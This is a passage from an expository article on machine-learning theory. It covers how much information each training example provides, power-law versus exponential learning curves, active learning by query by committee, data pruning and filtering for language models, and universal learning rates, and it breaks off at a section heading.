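Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely rules generates the data. There are ten bits to learn, so the gains cannot sum to more than ten bits, however many examples arrive. The average excess over the first 1,000 examples is therefore at most 0.01 bits, and since gains never increase, the excess after those examples is at most 0.01 bits too. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) uses the same step to show that the excess vanishes whenever the total grows more slowly than n. If the total is finite, the excess cannot stay proportional to 1/n forever, because the sum of 1/n is infinite. It could still fall more slowly than exponentially, for example in proportion to 1/n², which has a finite sum. But exponential decline is common when the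 possible rules are few and clearly different. For a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, there is one bit to learn, and the information in the next toss eventually shrinks by about 2% with every toss.

Specifying a continuous parameter exactly, such as the bias of a coin, would take infinitely many bits, and the data provide them ever more slowly. As in Stone's example, the uncertainty about each parameter shrinks as 1/√n, so each doubling of the data adds half a bit per parameter. Bialek and colleagues show that k parameters together give (k/2)·log₂ n bits, apart from a constant, however the parameters are expressed. Stone's formula is the case k = 1. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, the excess loss is about 0.005 nats.

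A formula for the total determines only the average gain over a stretch of examples. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the gain at a single example for a simple model of documents, using the fact that gains never rise. Between n and 1.01n examples, for instance, the total grows by (k/2)·ln 1.01. No gain in that stretch is larger than the gain at n, so the average gain there is a lower limit for the gain at n. The stretch just before n gives an upper limit in the same way. As the stretches get shorter, both limits approach k/(2n). In the document model, each text is about one of several topics, and each topic has its own word frequencies. Twenty topics and a vocabulary of 10,000 words make 199,980 parameters, so after a million documents the ideal learner's excess would be about 0.1 nats per document.

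The formula holds only when n is large compared with the complexity of the problem, but the data need not be fully independent. In *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data*, Morawski, Després and Rehm (2025) prove the same k/(2n) law for sequences with weakly dependent items, where n is the length of the observed sequence.

Jeon and Van Roy obtain similar bounds for more complicated sources. When a random deep network with P weights, L layers and output noise of variance σ² generates the data, an ideal learner's average excess over the first T examples is at most

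(P/2T) · (1 + ln(1 + 2LT/(σ²P))) nats.

For a million weights, ten layers, a noise variance of 1 and 100 million examples, the bound is 0.043 nats. The k/(2n) formula would give 0.005 nats for the last example. Much of the difference arises because the first figure is an average over the run, which includes the large early losses. The bound grows in proportion to the number of weights, whereas earlier worst-case bounds grew with the number of weights times the number of layers.

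### Sources that never run out

Bialek and colleagues study the question without assuming a model or parameters. They define the predictive information of a sequence as the mutual information between its past and its future. If the sequence follows a fixed but unknown rule and has no other long-range patterns, this equals the information the past contains about the rule. Their learning curve is the rate at which predictive information grows as the past gets longer.

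They first demonstrate the three cases with simulated chains of a billion binary digits, using a model of magnetism in which digits influence one another. In one chain, each digit depends on its neighbour with a fixed and known strength, so a longer past teaches nothing more and the predictive information stays constant. In another, the strength changes at random every 400,000 digits. An observer can estimate the current strength more precisely from a longer stretch, and the predictive information grows logarithmically. In the third, distant digits also influence one another, with a different strength for each distance, and all the strengths change every 400,000 digits. Longer stretches reveal weaker influences over larger distances, and the predictive information grows as a power of the length.

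In the same paper, Bialek and colleagues calculate one such power law in full. The task is to learn a smooth probability distribution over a line without assuming a formula for its shape. The learner behaves as if it divided the line into bins and estimated the height of each one. More data allow narrower bins, and the number of useful bins grows as √n. With √n parameters instead of k, the excess of k/(2n) becomes proportional to 1/√n, and the total information grows as √n. They expect that there is less to learn about smoother distributions and more about higher-dimensional ones, but they have not done those calculations.

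In all three cases, the total information useful for prediction grows more slowly than n, while the raw data grow in proportion to n. The useful fraction of the data therefore keeps shrinking, which Bialek and colleagues call a law of diminishing returns.

### What an exponent below 1 implies

If an ideal learner's excess loss falls as n^(−α) with α below 1, the area under its curve grows as n^(1−α). This eventually exceeds (k/2)·ln n for any fixed k, so no fixed set of parameters can fully describe the source. As n grows, the learner estimates new parameters as well as refining its estimates of the old ones.

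Jeon and Van Roy's most general result makes this more exact. Let R(ε) be the length, in nats, of the shortest description of the source that allows predictions with an excess loss of at most ε. For every choice of ε, the average excess over n examples is at most

R(ε)/n + ε.

The first term is the excess from having to learn the description, and the second is the excess from its inaccuracy. For k parameters, R(ε) grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and the best balance between the two terms gives an excess of roughly k/n. If R(ε) instead grows as ε^(−b), the best balance gives an excess proportional to n^(−1/(1+b)), and a lower bound has the same exponent. An exponent of 0.5 therefore means that halving the tolerated excess doubles the length of the description. With an exponent of 0.28, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for language models, each halving makes the description about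 six times as long.

The length of this description matters, not the number of parameters in the source. Jeon and Van Roy also analyse a network with infinitely many hidden units, most of which have very little influence on the output. A short description captures almost all of the network's behaviour, so the average excess falls roughly as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors.

For language models, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies an area of about 460 billion bits above the floor for a very large model that has seen 1.4 trillion tokens. The refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give about half as much. Both figures are upper limits on what an ideal learner would have needed to acquire, because some of a real learner's loss comes from using its data badly. A measured exponent below 1 also does not prove that the source is inexhaustible, since an inefficient learner can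 be slow even on a simple source. A finite source with very many parts, some common and some rare, can also produce a power law over any range yet measured and still run out later. Bialek and colleagues write only of "hints" that language belongs to the power-law class.

### Is there a universal speed limit?

Stone's limit cannot hold for every system. In the lamp puzzle, an ideal learner gets 0.999 bits from the 91st example, while the formula allows at most 0.008. The formula applies to estimating one quantity, but most learning problems involve many. With k parameters, each example can carry about k times as much information.

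The derivation also has a logical gap. Among all distributions with a given standard deviation, the bell curve has the largest entropy, so Stone's expressions for H(n) and H(n+1) are both upper bounds. Subtracting one upper bound from another does not give an upper bound on the difference. If A is at most 10 and B is at most 9, A − B can still be 7.

The half-bit rule can fail even for a single unknown quantity, because it requires probabilities that change smoothly with that quantity. Suppose buses run at regular intervals and a passenger who turns up at random times wants to know the interval. Every wait is shorter than the interval, and the longest of n waits typically falls short by about 1/n of the interval. The uncertainty therefore shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n, and each doubling of the number of waits adds one bit, twice what Stone's formula allows. The rule fails here because the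 probability drops abruptly to zero for waits longer than the interval.

Stone extends the claim to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback on its own attempts, arguing that the environment is constant. But the system's attempts influence which examples it gets, so the examples are not independent. For example, a player who guesses a hidden number from "higher" and "lower" answers can gain a full bit from every question by always asking about the middle of the remaining range.

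For any learner, a signal cannot carry more information on average than its entropy. A pass or fail result therefore carries at most one bit on average, and it reaches that limit only if both results are equally likely. If a system already passes 90% of the time, the limit is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits. These limits apply even when a language model writes thousands of words before a checker marks the answer right or wrong. The next token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle carry up to 16.6 bits, although a trained model can already predict most of that information. Replacing pass or fail with a sixteen-level score would raise the limit on the feedback to four bits.

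Stone's argument shows only that an ideal learner with independent examples from a fixed source never gets more information, on average, from a later example than from an earlier one. The half-bit rule is correct for one smoothly varying quantity when n is large. In other problems, the rate depends on how much there is to learn, and no single formula covers them all.

### Why bits are not accuracy

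*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that information equals excess loss only for log loss. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. Suppose a spam filter has correctly separated all emails into two groups, but has no information about which group is spam. One labelled email provides that one bit and raises the filter's accuracy from 50% to 100%. Another filter may need thousands of emails to correct its estimate of how often a certain kind of email is spam from 85% to 90%. This improves its log loss but doesn't change its labels, so its accuracy stays the same.

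For two classes, Pinsker's inequality implies that the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the excess log loss in nats. An excess loss of 0.005 nats therefore guarantees an error rate within ten percentage points of the best possible, though the actual error is often much closer to the best possible than that. If the excess loss falls as a power law with exponent α, the excess error is only guaranteed to fall with exponent α/2, but it may fall faster.

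### Learners with limited computing power

Real learners can lose information that the data contain. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, which deals with programs that learn from people's corrections to image outlines, separates the information in the data from the learner's waste, which is the difference between its loss and that of an ideal learner with the same data. Another round of corrections improves predictions on average only if the information it provides is greater than the increase in waste. A program may get worse with more data if it fits the corrections badly or damages its predictions elsewhere while fitting them. It can also improve by more than the new information if an update reduces earlier waste. When Yan and colleagues measured rises in error, the additional examples still carried information, but the learners handled it poorly.

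Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, divide the loss of a trained network into four parts. The first is the unpredictability of the data, and the second is the error that remains because the network is too small to represent the source. Together these set the floor for the loss. More data can remove the third part, estimation error. The fourth, inferential error, arises when the network's predictions do not make the best use of what its weights contain. Jeon and Van Roy lacked adequate tools to analyze inferential error and set it to zero for the rest of the paper, so their results describe what is possible rather than what a given training method achieves. The analysis also assumes that training settles on a final function that does not depend on which examples were drawn.

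Limited computing power also changes what counts as information. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed, say 128 bits, into a long stream of digits. For an observer with unlimited computing power, the stream contains at most 128 bits to learn, after which every digit is predictable. An observer with realistic computing power cannot distinguish the stream from pure noise and learns nothing from it. Conversely, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games, gained almost no information by the standard definitions, because it started from short rules and a short training algorithm. Yet its large network ended up playing better than any human.

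Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure called epiplexity. Among models that run within a fixed computing budget, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and the extra information needed to reconstruct the data from it. Epiplexity is the information in the model, and the extra information counts as noise at that budget. Random digits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Epiplexity can change with the computing budget and with the order of the data. For example, language models learn English text better from left to right than in reverse, although the total information, by the standard definition, is the same in both directions.

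A simple estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, which adds up the differences between the predictions of a teacher model and those of a student that learns from it. The area estimate resembles the identity for ideal learners but measures the area down to the final loss instead of the floor. If the loss follows a power law with exponent α below 1, the area above the final loss is α times the area above the floor. With α = 0.28, the estimate leaves out almost three quarters of the area above the floor.

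In experiments by Finzi and colleagues, models trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to do better on unfamiliar tasks. The measure also helps explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. The researchers stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task, since a model may learn a great deal of structure that is irrelevant to that task.

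The proof that information per example never rises assumes that the learner has already extracted everything from the earlier examples, so it doesn't apply to a limited learner. For example, a student who has just learned to read gets more from the next page than from all the pages before. An exact copy of a noise-free example gives an ideal learner no information, but a real learner may still learn something from seeing it again.

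## Can well-chosen examples make error fall exponentially?

Random examples usually give even an ideal learner less and less new information. A learner that chooses which examples to have labelled can avoid this, just as a player can find a hidden number quickly by always asking whether it is above the middle of the remaining range. The learner's error can then fall exponentially with the number of labelled examples. This requires reliable labels and a suitable set of candidate rules, and much of the advantage disappears if the count also includes examples that the learner looked at but did not have labelled.

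### The high-low game

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) analyses a version of this guessing game. A threshold lies between 0 and 1, with every position equally likely. Each example is a number between 0 and 1, labelled "below" or "above" the threshold. After n examples, the threshold must lie between the largest number labelled "below" and the smallest labelled "above", an interval of length V. The learner picks a threshold at random from this interval and uses it to label new numbers. Two random points in an interval of length V are V/3 apart on average, so the expected error is V/3.

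If the examples are random, the next number lands inside the interval with probability V. A number outside it teaches the learner nothing, and one inside gives half a nat on average, so the expected information gain is V/2 nats. The threshold and the n examples together are n + 1 random points, which cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 2 gaps. V is made up of the two gaps next to the threshold, so it averages 2/(n + 2), and

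expected error = 2 / (3(n + 2)).

A learner that can choose the numbers asks about the middle of the interval every time. Each label then gives exactly one bit and halves the interval, so

expected error = 2^(−n) / 3.

| Labelled examples | Error, random examples | Error, bisection | Information in the next random example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.00033 | 0.12 bits |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.00000032 | 0.07 bits |

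Ten more random examples nearly halve the error, while ten more well-chosen questions divide it by 1,024. Matching 20 well-chosen questions would take about 2.1 million random examples. In this game, one more question reduces the error about as much as doubling the number of random examples.

### From information to error

The learner's uncertainty about the threshold is the logarithm of V, and its error is proportional to V. Gaining g nats of information therefore typically multiplies the error by exp(−g). If every example gives g nats, the error after n examples is proportional to exp(−g·n), which is a saturating exponential with a floor of zero.

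With random examples, the gain is V/2 and so shrinks along with the error. If n is treated as continuous, the interval shrinks at the rate

dV/dn = −V · V/2.

Starting from V = 1, the solution is V = 2/(n + 2), the same formula as before. Error falls exponentially when information gain stays above a positive constant, and follows a 1/n curve when the gain is proportional to the error.

This works only if error falls as uncertainty falls, which did not happen in the lamp puzzle. There must also be an unlimited amount to learn, as there is when a threshold can lie anywhere on a line.

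### Asking where a committee disagrees

Most problems have no obvious middle to ask about. A perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the total. The combinations of weights that fit all the labels so far form a complicated region in a space with one dimension per weight, and it is usually impractical to find a question that cuts this region in half.

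Seung and colleagues therefore propose query by committee. The learner draws several perceptrons at random from those that fit the data. It then goes through random inputs until the committee splits evenly on one, and asks for that input's label. A very large committee comes close to bisection. Even a committee of two gains about 0.82 bits per question in the high-low game.

For a perceptron with k weights and random inputs, the information gain is again proportional to the error, and the error falls as 1/n. When a committee chooses the inputs, the gain levels off at a positive value g, and the error eventually falls as exp(−g·n/k). At the maximum gain of one bit per question, halving the error takes k questions, or a thousand for a perceptron with a thousand weights. In simulations with a committee of two, chosen inputs did hardly better than random ones at first, when there were few examples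 per weight.

These results came from a statistical physics method that relies on simplifying assumptions, and Seung and colleagues left open when steady information gain makes error fall exponentially. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) answered this in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* by proving that prediction error falls exponentially with the number of questions if the expected information gain of a two-member committee's questions never drops below a fixed positive value.

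The theorem assumes that:

- the labels contain no mistakes;
- the true rule is a random draw from a prior that the learner knows;
- the inputs are independent draws from a fixed source;
- the class of candidate rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility;
- the learner can draw committee members at random from the rules that still fit.

Perceptrons meet the condition on information gain if their inputs and weights are spread evenly over all directions.

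Other problems do not meet this condition. Suppose one of 1,000 components is faulty and a technician can test only one at a time. The first test gives 0.011 bits of information whichever component the technician picks, so choosing carefully does not help. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) measures this difficulty with the disagreement coefficient, which compares the share of inputs on which the remaining rules disagree with how far those rules are from the truth. The coefficient is 2 for a threshold on a line and about 500 for the faulty component. The paper proves that, without noise, the share of inputs on which the rules disagree halves after a number of labels roughly proportional to this coefficient times the VC dimension.

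### The cost of finding a good question

In the high-low game, a learner that takes its numbers from a random stream needs 1/V draws on average to get one inside the interval. After 20 halvings, that is about a million draws for a single useful question. Over the whole game, the learner looks at roughly 2^n numbers to ask n questions. Its error therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels, but is only proportional to 1 divided by the number of inputs it has looked at, the same rate as with random labelled examples.

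Needing fewer labels can still be very useful. A hospital, for example, may have millions of scans on file but only a few hours of a radiologist's time to label them. Seung and colleagues point out that the time spent searching for a useful input grows as the inverse of the error, and that constructing an input directly avoids the search. This is easy with numbers but harder with images, because a synthetic picture halfway between a 3 and an 8 may look like neither to the person labelling it.

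### Wrong labels and wrong assumptions

If one label in ten is wrong at random, each label gives at most 0.53 bits of information instead of one. The error can still fall exponentially, but at about half the speed. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) describes the general conditions for this: the chance of a wrong label stays clearly below one half everywhere, the best possible rule is among those the learner can choose from, and the disagreement coefficient is bounded.

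Labels are often least reliable near the boundary, where a good learner requests them. Suppose the chance of a correct label is one half plus the distance from the threshold. A label at a distance of 0.01 then provides only 0.0003 bits of information. Locating the threshold to within a small distance d takes about 1/d² labels chosen near it and leaves an excess error of about d², so the excess error falls as 1/n. With random examples, only a share of about d lands close enough to help, so the same precision takes about 1/d³ labels and the excess error falls as n^(−2/3). Choosing the examples raises the exponent from 2/3 to 1, but the curve is still a power law.

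*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) reports that this kind of noise rules out an exponential speed-up in general, because of the hard examples near the boundary. The speed-up returns if the learner may decline to answer and is penalized slightly less for doing so than for guessing at random. If only the overall noise rate is known, no method can be guaranteed to reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor, according to *Activized Learning* (2011).

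A wrong model class can do more damage than noise. If all numbers above 0.3 have the label "above", except those from 0.49 to 0.51, the best single threshold is 0.3, which is wrong on 2% of numbers. Bisection first tests 0.5, finds the label "below", and from then on searches only larger numbers. It converges exponentially fast to 0.51, a threshold that is wrong on 19% of numbers. With enough random examples, a learner would have settled near 0.3.

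### Discarding examples from a labelled data set

Many large data sets are already labelled, so the remaining choice is which examples to leave out of training. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether such pruning could make error fall faster than a power law. In their theory, a "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs. They train a "probe" perceptron briefly on these data and score each example by its distance from the probe's decision boundary. They keep the examples closest to the boundary, which count as the hardest, and train a new perceptron on them from scratch.

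Keeping a fixed share of the data makes the error fall exponentially at first, but it then returns to a 1/n curve, where n is the number of examples kept. The exponent is therefore the same as without pruning. The error keeps falling exponentially only if the share kept shrinks as the original pool grows, so that the remaining examples lie ever closer to the boundary. The information gain per kept example then approaches one nat, or 1.44 bits.

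When a learner chooses its own questions, a yes-or-no label can give it at most one bit of information on average. The extra information comes from how the examples are selected, because picking those right next to the teacher's boundary requires knowing where that boundary is. Sorscher and colleagues give the same explanation for why error falls even faster than exponentially in their theory.

A real probe only approximates the teacher's boundary. If its boundary is tilted by 10 degrees from the teacher's, it misclassifies about 5.6% of inputs, and in the long run keeping less than 24% of the data brings no benefit. At 20 degrees, the probe misclassifies 11% and the minimum share is 46%. Once pruning reaches this minimum, the curve becomes a power law again.

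Heavy pruning can also hurt performance when data are scarce. With a small pool, the new perceptron learned less from the hardest examples than from a random selection. The easiest examples were the better choice because they show roughly where the boundary lies. The best share to keep was also larger than with a large pool. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal with a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

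They also tested pruning on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In all three cases, error fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger pools more severely. On SVHN, error returned to a power law when the pruning scores came from a probe trained for only 4 passes through the data, but did not within the range tested when the probe was trained for 40. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. With all the images, accuracy was 90.85%.

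| Share of ImageNet kept | Random choice | Memorisation score | Score without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.82% | 90.21% | 90.25% |
| 80% | 89.88% | 90.66% | 90.47% |
| 70% | 89.11% | 89.84% | 89.46% |
| 60% | 88.21% | 89.03% | 88.55% |

The memorisation score, which takes a lot of computation, measures how much the predicted probability of an image's label rises when that image is in the training set. The score without labels groups similar images and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard. With either score, discarding a fifth of ImageNet lowered accuracy by less than half a point. At 60%, accuracy fell by 1.5 points even with the best of the ten scores tested. These savings are useful, but much smaller than an exponential fall in error would allow.

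Pruning worked better for a network pretrained on another large image dataset. After pruning, fine-tuning this network on only 10% of CIFAR-10 matched the result of fine-tuning it on the whole set. The network had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining, which the horizontal axis does not count.

### Does better selection change the exponent?

If selecting examples lowers only the constant A in a power law A·n^(−α), a selected dataset matches an ordinary one that is larger by the same factor at every size. If selection raises the exponent α, that factor grows with the size of the dataset. Suppose selected text is no better than ordinary text at a billion tokens but raises the exponent from 0.28 to 0.35. A trillion selected tokens would then match 5.6 trillion ordinary ones.

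Zhang and Du (2025), in *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*, argue that a fixed selection rule cannot improve the exponent. They describe learning as picking up ever fainter patterns, whose strengths fall as a power law. A rule that gives no example more than C times its usual weight can strengthen any pattern by at most a factor of C, so it helps only over a limited range. An ideal rule that kept shifting weight to what the model had not yet learned could improve the exponent, but it would need perfect knowledge of the model's progress. They study scaling with training time rather than n, so the result applies to n only by analogy. It fits the findings of Sorscher and colleagues, since keeping a fixed share of the data limits each example's weight, while keeping an ever smaller share does not.

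In at least one setting, pruning improves the exponent even when n counts the whole pool. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a linear classifier trained with squared loss. Its error falls as n^(−1/2) when it trains on the whole pool, but as 1/n when it trains on only the hardest examples, keeping twice as many examples as there are input features. With 40 features, that means keeping 80 examples, however large the pool.

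But 1/n is also the best rate any learner could achieve on this problem with the full pool. Pruning makes up for the inefficiency of squared loss, which is a poor fit for classification. The result also requires correct labels and a difficulty score based on the true boundary, which someone who still needs to train a classifier would not have.

Under less ideal conditions, pruning often doesn't help. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, simulated small and large data sets, each with accurate and with inaccurate labels. Keeping only hard examples gave the lowest error when data were plentiful and the labels accurate. In the other three combinations, keeping all the examples gave the lowest error.

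Dohmatob and colleagues use this to explain conflicting results on teaching language models mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 16.5% of the problems before any further training. It solved 56.7% after training on 1,000 selected examples, 53.3% after training on the full pool of 59,000 they came from, and 50.2% after training on a different set of 114,000. The competition has 30 problems a year, so the selected examples beat the full pool by one problem. More data helped a great deal on the hardest problems, where the score rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million, although 10,000 examples did better than 114,000. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from a few hard examples where it is already competent but needs many examples where it is weak. The data sets also differed in source and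 quality, so these scores don't form a learning curve and can't be used to estimate an exponent.

For the first stage of language-model training, the largest of these studies suggests that selecting examples improves the constant. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from standard tests. Across more than 500 models and a thousandfold range of computation, training on the selected pages matched the results of strong existing filters with 1.8 to 2.8 times less computation. If selection had made the exponent much better, these savings would probably have varied more. The study measured test accuracy against computation, so it provides little direct evidence about the exponent in n. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) proposes that pruning could raise the exponent by making common and rare patterns more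 equal in frequency, but leaves this to future work.

The best share of web pages to keep also rose with the computing budget, from 3% at 10^20 operations to 30% at 10^23. In the perceptron theory, the share kept should instead shrink as the pool grows. The two results are compatible because in the theory a larger pool is always available, whereas training a large language model can use up the best pages before the computing budget runs out.

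Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering helps when computing power is no longer the main constraint. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They then trained models of several sizes, repeating the same text many times, for as long as it helped. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without filtering, however long it trained.

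Even very poor text helped the larger models. Adding web pages with their words in random order improved the results of a 330-million-parameter model after enough training. A filter that makes training more efficient per token kept can therefore still discard useful text. For the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would start to give better results than text selected by a widely used filter at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They expect filtering to remain worthwhile below that level.

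## Which rates are possible when examples are drawn at random?

A learner that cannot choose its examples can still have an exponential learning curve, but only on some problems. Learning theorists have studied the possible rates in two ways. The older way is to look for a single guarantee that covers every possible source of data, which gives power laws. The newer way is to fix the source and let the number of examples grow. This allows exponential curves, but also curves so slow that no rate can be guaranteed in advance.

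### The worst case when a perfect rule exists

The classical guarantee depends on how flexible the learner's candidate rules are, as measured by their VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the thresholds of the high-low game, because they can give a single number either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers "above" and the larger "below". It is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane, because lines can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen.

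If the class contains a rule that makes no mistakes, the best guarantee that holds for all sources of examples is an expected error of order d/n, where d is the VC dimension of the class and n is the number of training examples. If d is infinite, there is no such guarantee.

A simple distribution of emails shows why no rate faster than d/n is possible. Suppose that d − 1 rare kinds of email each make up a share 1/n of all mail, that the class allows either label for each kind, and that the rest of the mail is easy to label. After n emails, each rare kind has about a 37% chance of being absent from the training data, in which case the learner has to guess its label. The expected error is therefore about 0.18·(d − 1)/n.

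### Noise slows the guarantee down

Often no rule in the class is perfect, because the labels contain mistakes or the rules are too simple. The guaranteed excess error over the best rule in the class then falls only as √(d/n). With d = 10 and constants ignored, guaranteeing an excess error of at most 1% takes 1,000 examples if a perfect rule exists and 100,000 if not. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that real curves can differ from such bounds in shape as well as height, and can include sudden drops.

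The square root comes from the difficulty of detecting a small bias. If 51% of emails of some kind are spam, labelling them "not spam" causes two extra mistakes per hundred, but it takes on the order of 10,000 such emails to tell 51% from 49%. In general, a bias of γ takes about 1/γ² examples to detect, so after n examples a learner may still be wrong about a bias of around 1/√n. No method avoids this in the worst case. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) derived lower bounds for any learning method, both when the class contains a perfect rule and when it doesn't.

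Milder noise gives rates in between, such as the previous section's n^(−2/3) for labels that are less reliable near a threshold. More generally, suppose the chance of a correct label is one half plus a constant times the distance from the threshold to the power b. Misplacing the threshold by a small distance δ then costs about δ^(1+b) in error. About n·δ examples land that close to it, and the learner needs about 1/δ^(2b) of them to notice the mistake. Setting these two numbers equal gives

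excess error ∝ n^(−(1+b)/(1+2b)).

The exponent is 1 if labels are equally reliable everywhere (b = 0), 2/3 if b is 1, and close to 1/2 if b is large. Theorists call assumptions of this kind Tsybakov noise conditions.

The rate also depends on the learning method. Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992), in *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, obtained the exponent of 2/3 for a learner that minimises its training mistakes. Maximum likelihood, which fits a whole probability distribution, reached a rate of 1/n if it could represent the true distribution, but otherwise generally settled on the wrong boundary. Amari et al. (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, used an approximation from statistical physics. They found that error falls as 1/√n for a deterministic machine with noisy labels, and towards a floor as 1/n for a machine with random outputs. Without noise,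 it falls as 1/n if only one setting of the machine is correct and as 1/n² if a whole region of settings is.

Changing the loss can have as large an effect as removing the noise. For a finite class of M rules, *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* (2009) gives a worst-case excess of about √(ln M / n) for classification errors but (ln M)/n for squared loss and log loss. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, these are 0.026 and 0.0007. To reach the faster rate, the learner must average the predictions of several rules, because picking a single rule gives only the √(ln M / n) rate. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, explain that averaging lowers the squared loss by the variance of the rules' predictions, which makes up for giving some weight to bad rules.

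### Smooth functions of many inputs

Sometimes the target is a number, and all the learner can assume is that it varies smoothly with the inputs. If the function has m inputs and s bounded derivatives, the best worst-case squared error falls as

n^(−2s/(2s+m)).

This rate comes from a trade-off like the one in the binning example of Bialek and colleagues. The learner can cut the space of inputs into cubes of side h and fit a simple formula inside each. Smoothness keeps the formula's squared error to about h^(2s). Each cube receives about n·h^m examples, so noise adds a squared error of about 1/(n·h^m). Smaller cubes reduce the first error and increase the second, and the two are equal when h is n^(−1/(2s+m)).

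For a function with two derivatives, the number of inputs makes an enormous difference:

| Inputs | Exponent | Data needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times as much |
| 20 | 0.17 | 64 times as much |
| 100 | 0.038 | 67 million times as much |

With 100 inputs, the function would need 200 derivatives to bring the exponent back to 0.80. The guarantee is weaker still if an opponent picks the examples. For squared loss and a function with s derivatives and m inputs, the bounds in *Online Nonparametric Regression with General Loss Functions* (2015) imply an exponent of s/m when m is more than twice s. With two derivatives and 20 inputs, the exponent is 0.10.

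### Exponential curves under a 1/n envelope

The source that proved the d/n rate had rare emails with a share of 1/n, so it changed with the size of the training set. A real source does not become harder because someone has collected more data. If a single rare kind of email has a fixed share p, and the learner guesses its label at random until it has seen one, the expected error is

½ · p · (1 − p)^n,

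which is exponential in n for every value of p.

| Training emails | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Worst p for this n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0174 | 0.0045 | 0.00050 | 0.0175 |
| 100 | 0.0000013 | 0.0018 | 0.00045 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | about 10^(−47) | 0.0000002 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |

The last column falls tenfold whenever n grows tenfold, so it is a 1/n curve, even though each source in the table has an exponential curve. This happens because the worst share is always 1/(n + 1), so a different source is the worst case at each n. The 1/√n rate for noisy labels can arise in the same way, since the chance of misjudging any fixed bias falls exponentially.

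Bousquet and colleagues argue that in practice people measure the curve for a fixed source. To observe the worst-case curve, someone would have to measure learning curves for many sources and keep only the highest error at each n.

### Three rates and no fourth

"A Theory of Universal Learning" (2020) proves a theorem about classification with two labels, independent examples and a class of rules that can get the error arbitrarily close to zero. A class is learnable at rate R if one learner has expected error at most C·R(c·n) after n examples from any source that meets these conditions. The constants C and c may depend on the source, whereas in the worst-case theory they may not. The theorem shows that the best rate for every class with more than two rules is exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow, so it is never 1/√n or 1/n².

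A finite class is always learnable at an exponential rate, and the proof is short. Suppose there are M rules and at least one is perfect. Let ε be the smallest error rate among the imperfect ones. An imperfect rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The chance that any imperfect rule survives is therefore less than M·(1 − ε)^n. A learner that picks any rule that fits the data makes mistakes only if it picks one of these survivors, so

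expected error ≤ M·(1 − ε)^n ≤ M·exp(−ε·n).

With 1,024 rules and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.044 after 1,000 examples and 0.000002 after 2,000. With fewer than about 690 examples, the bound is larger than 1 and therefore useless. A faster rate is impossible in general, because there is always an exponentially small chance that all n examples are ones on which the remaining rules agree.

Thresholds on a line are learnable at a rate of 1/n, as in the high-low game, and no faster. For any learner, there is some fixed source on which the error exceeds a constant divided by n for infinitely many n. The proof for finite classes fails here because thresholds can have error rates arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no smallest ε.

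If the thresholds and inputs must be whole numbers, the rate becomes exponential again. The learner makes no more mistakes once it has seen the nearest number in the source on each side of the threshold, and the chance of missing either one shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

No rate can be guaranteed for the class of all possible functions. Some learners have error that goes to zero on every source, but for any learner and any rate, however slow, there is a source on which its error exceeds that rate infinitely often. One such rate is 1/ln(ln n), which falls only from 0.52 at a thousand examples to 0.33 at a billion.

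### The trees that separate the cases

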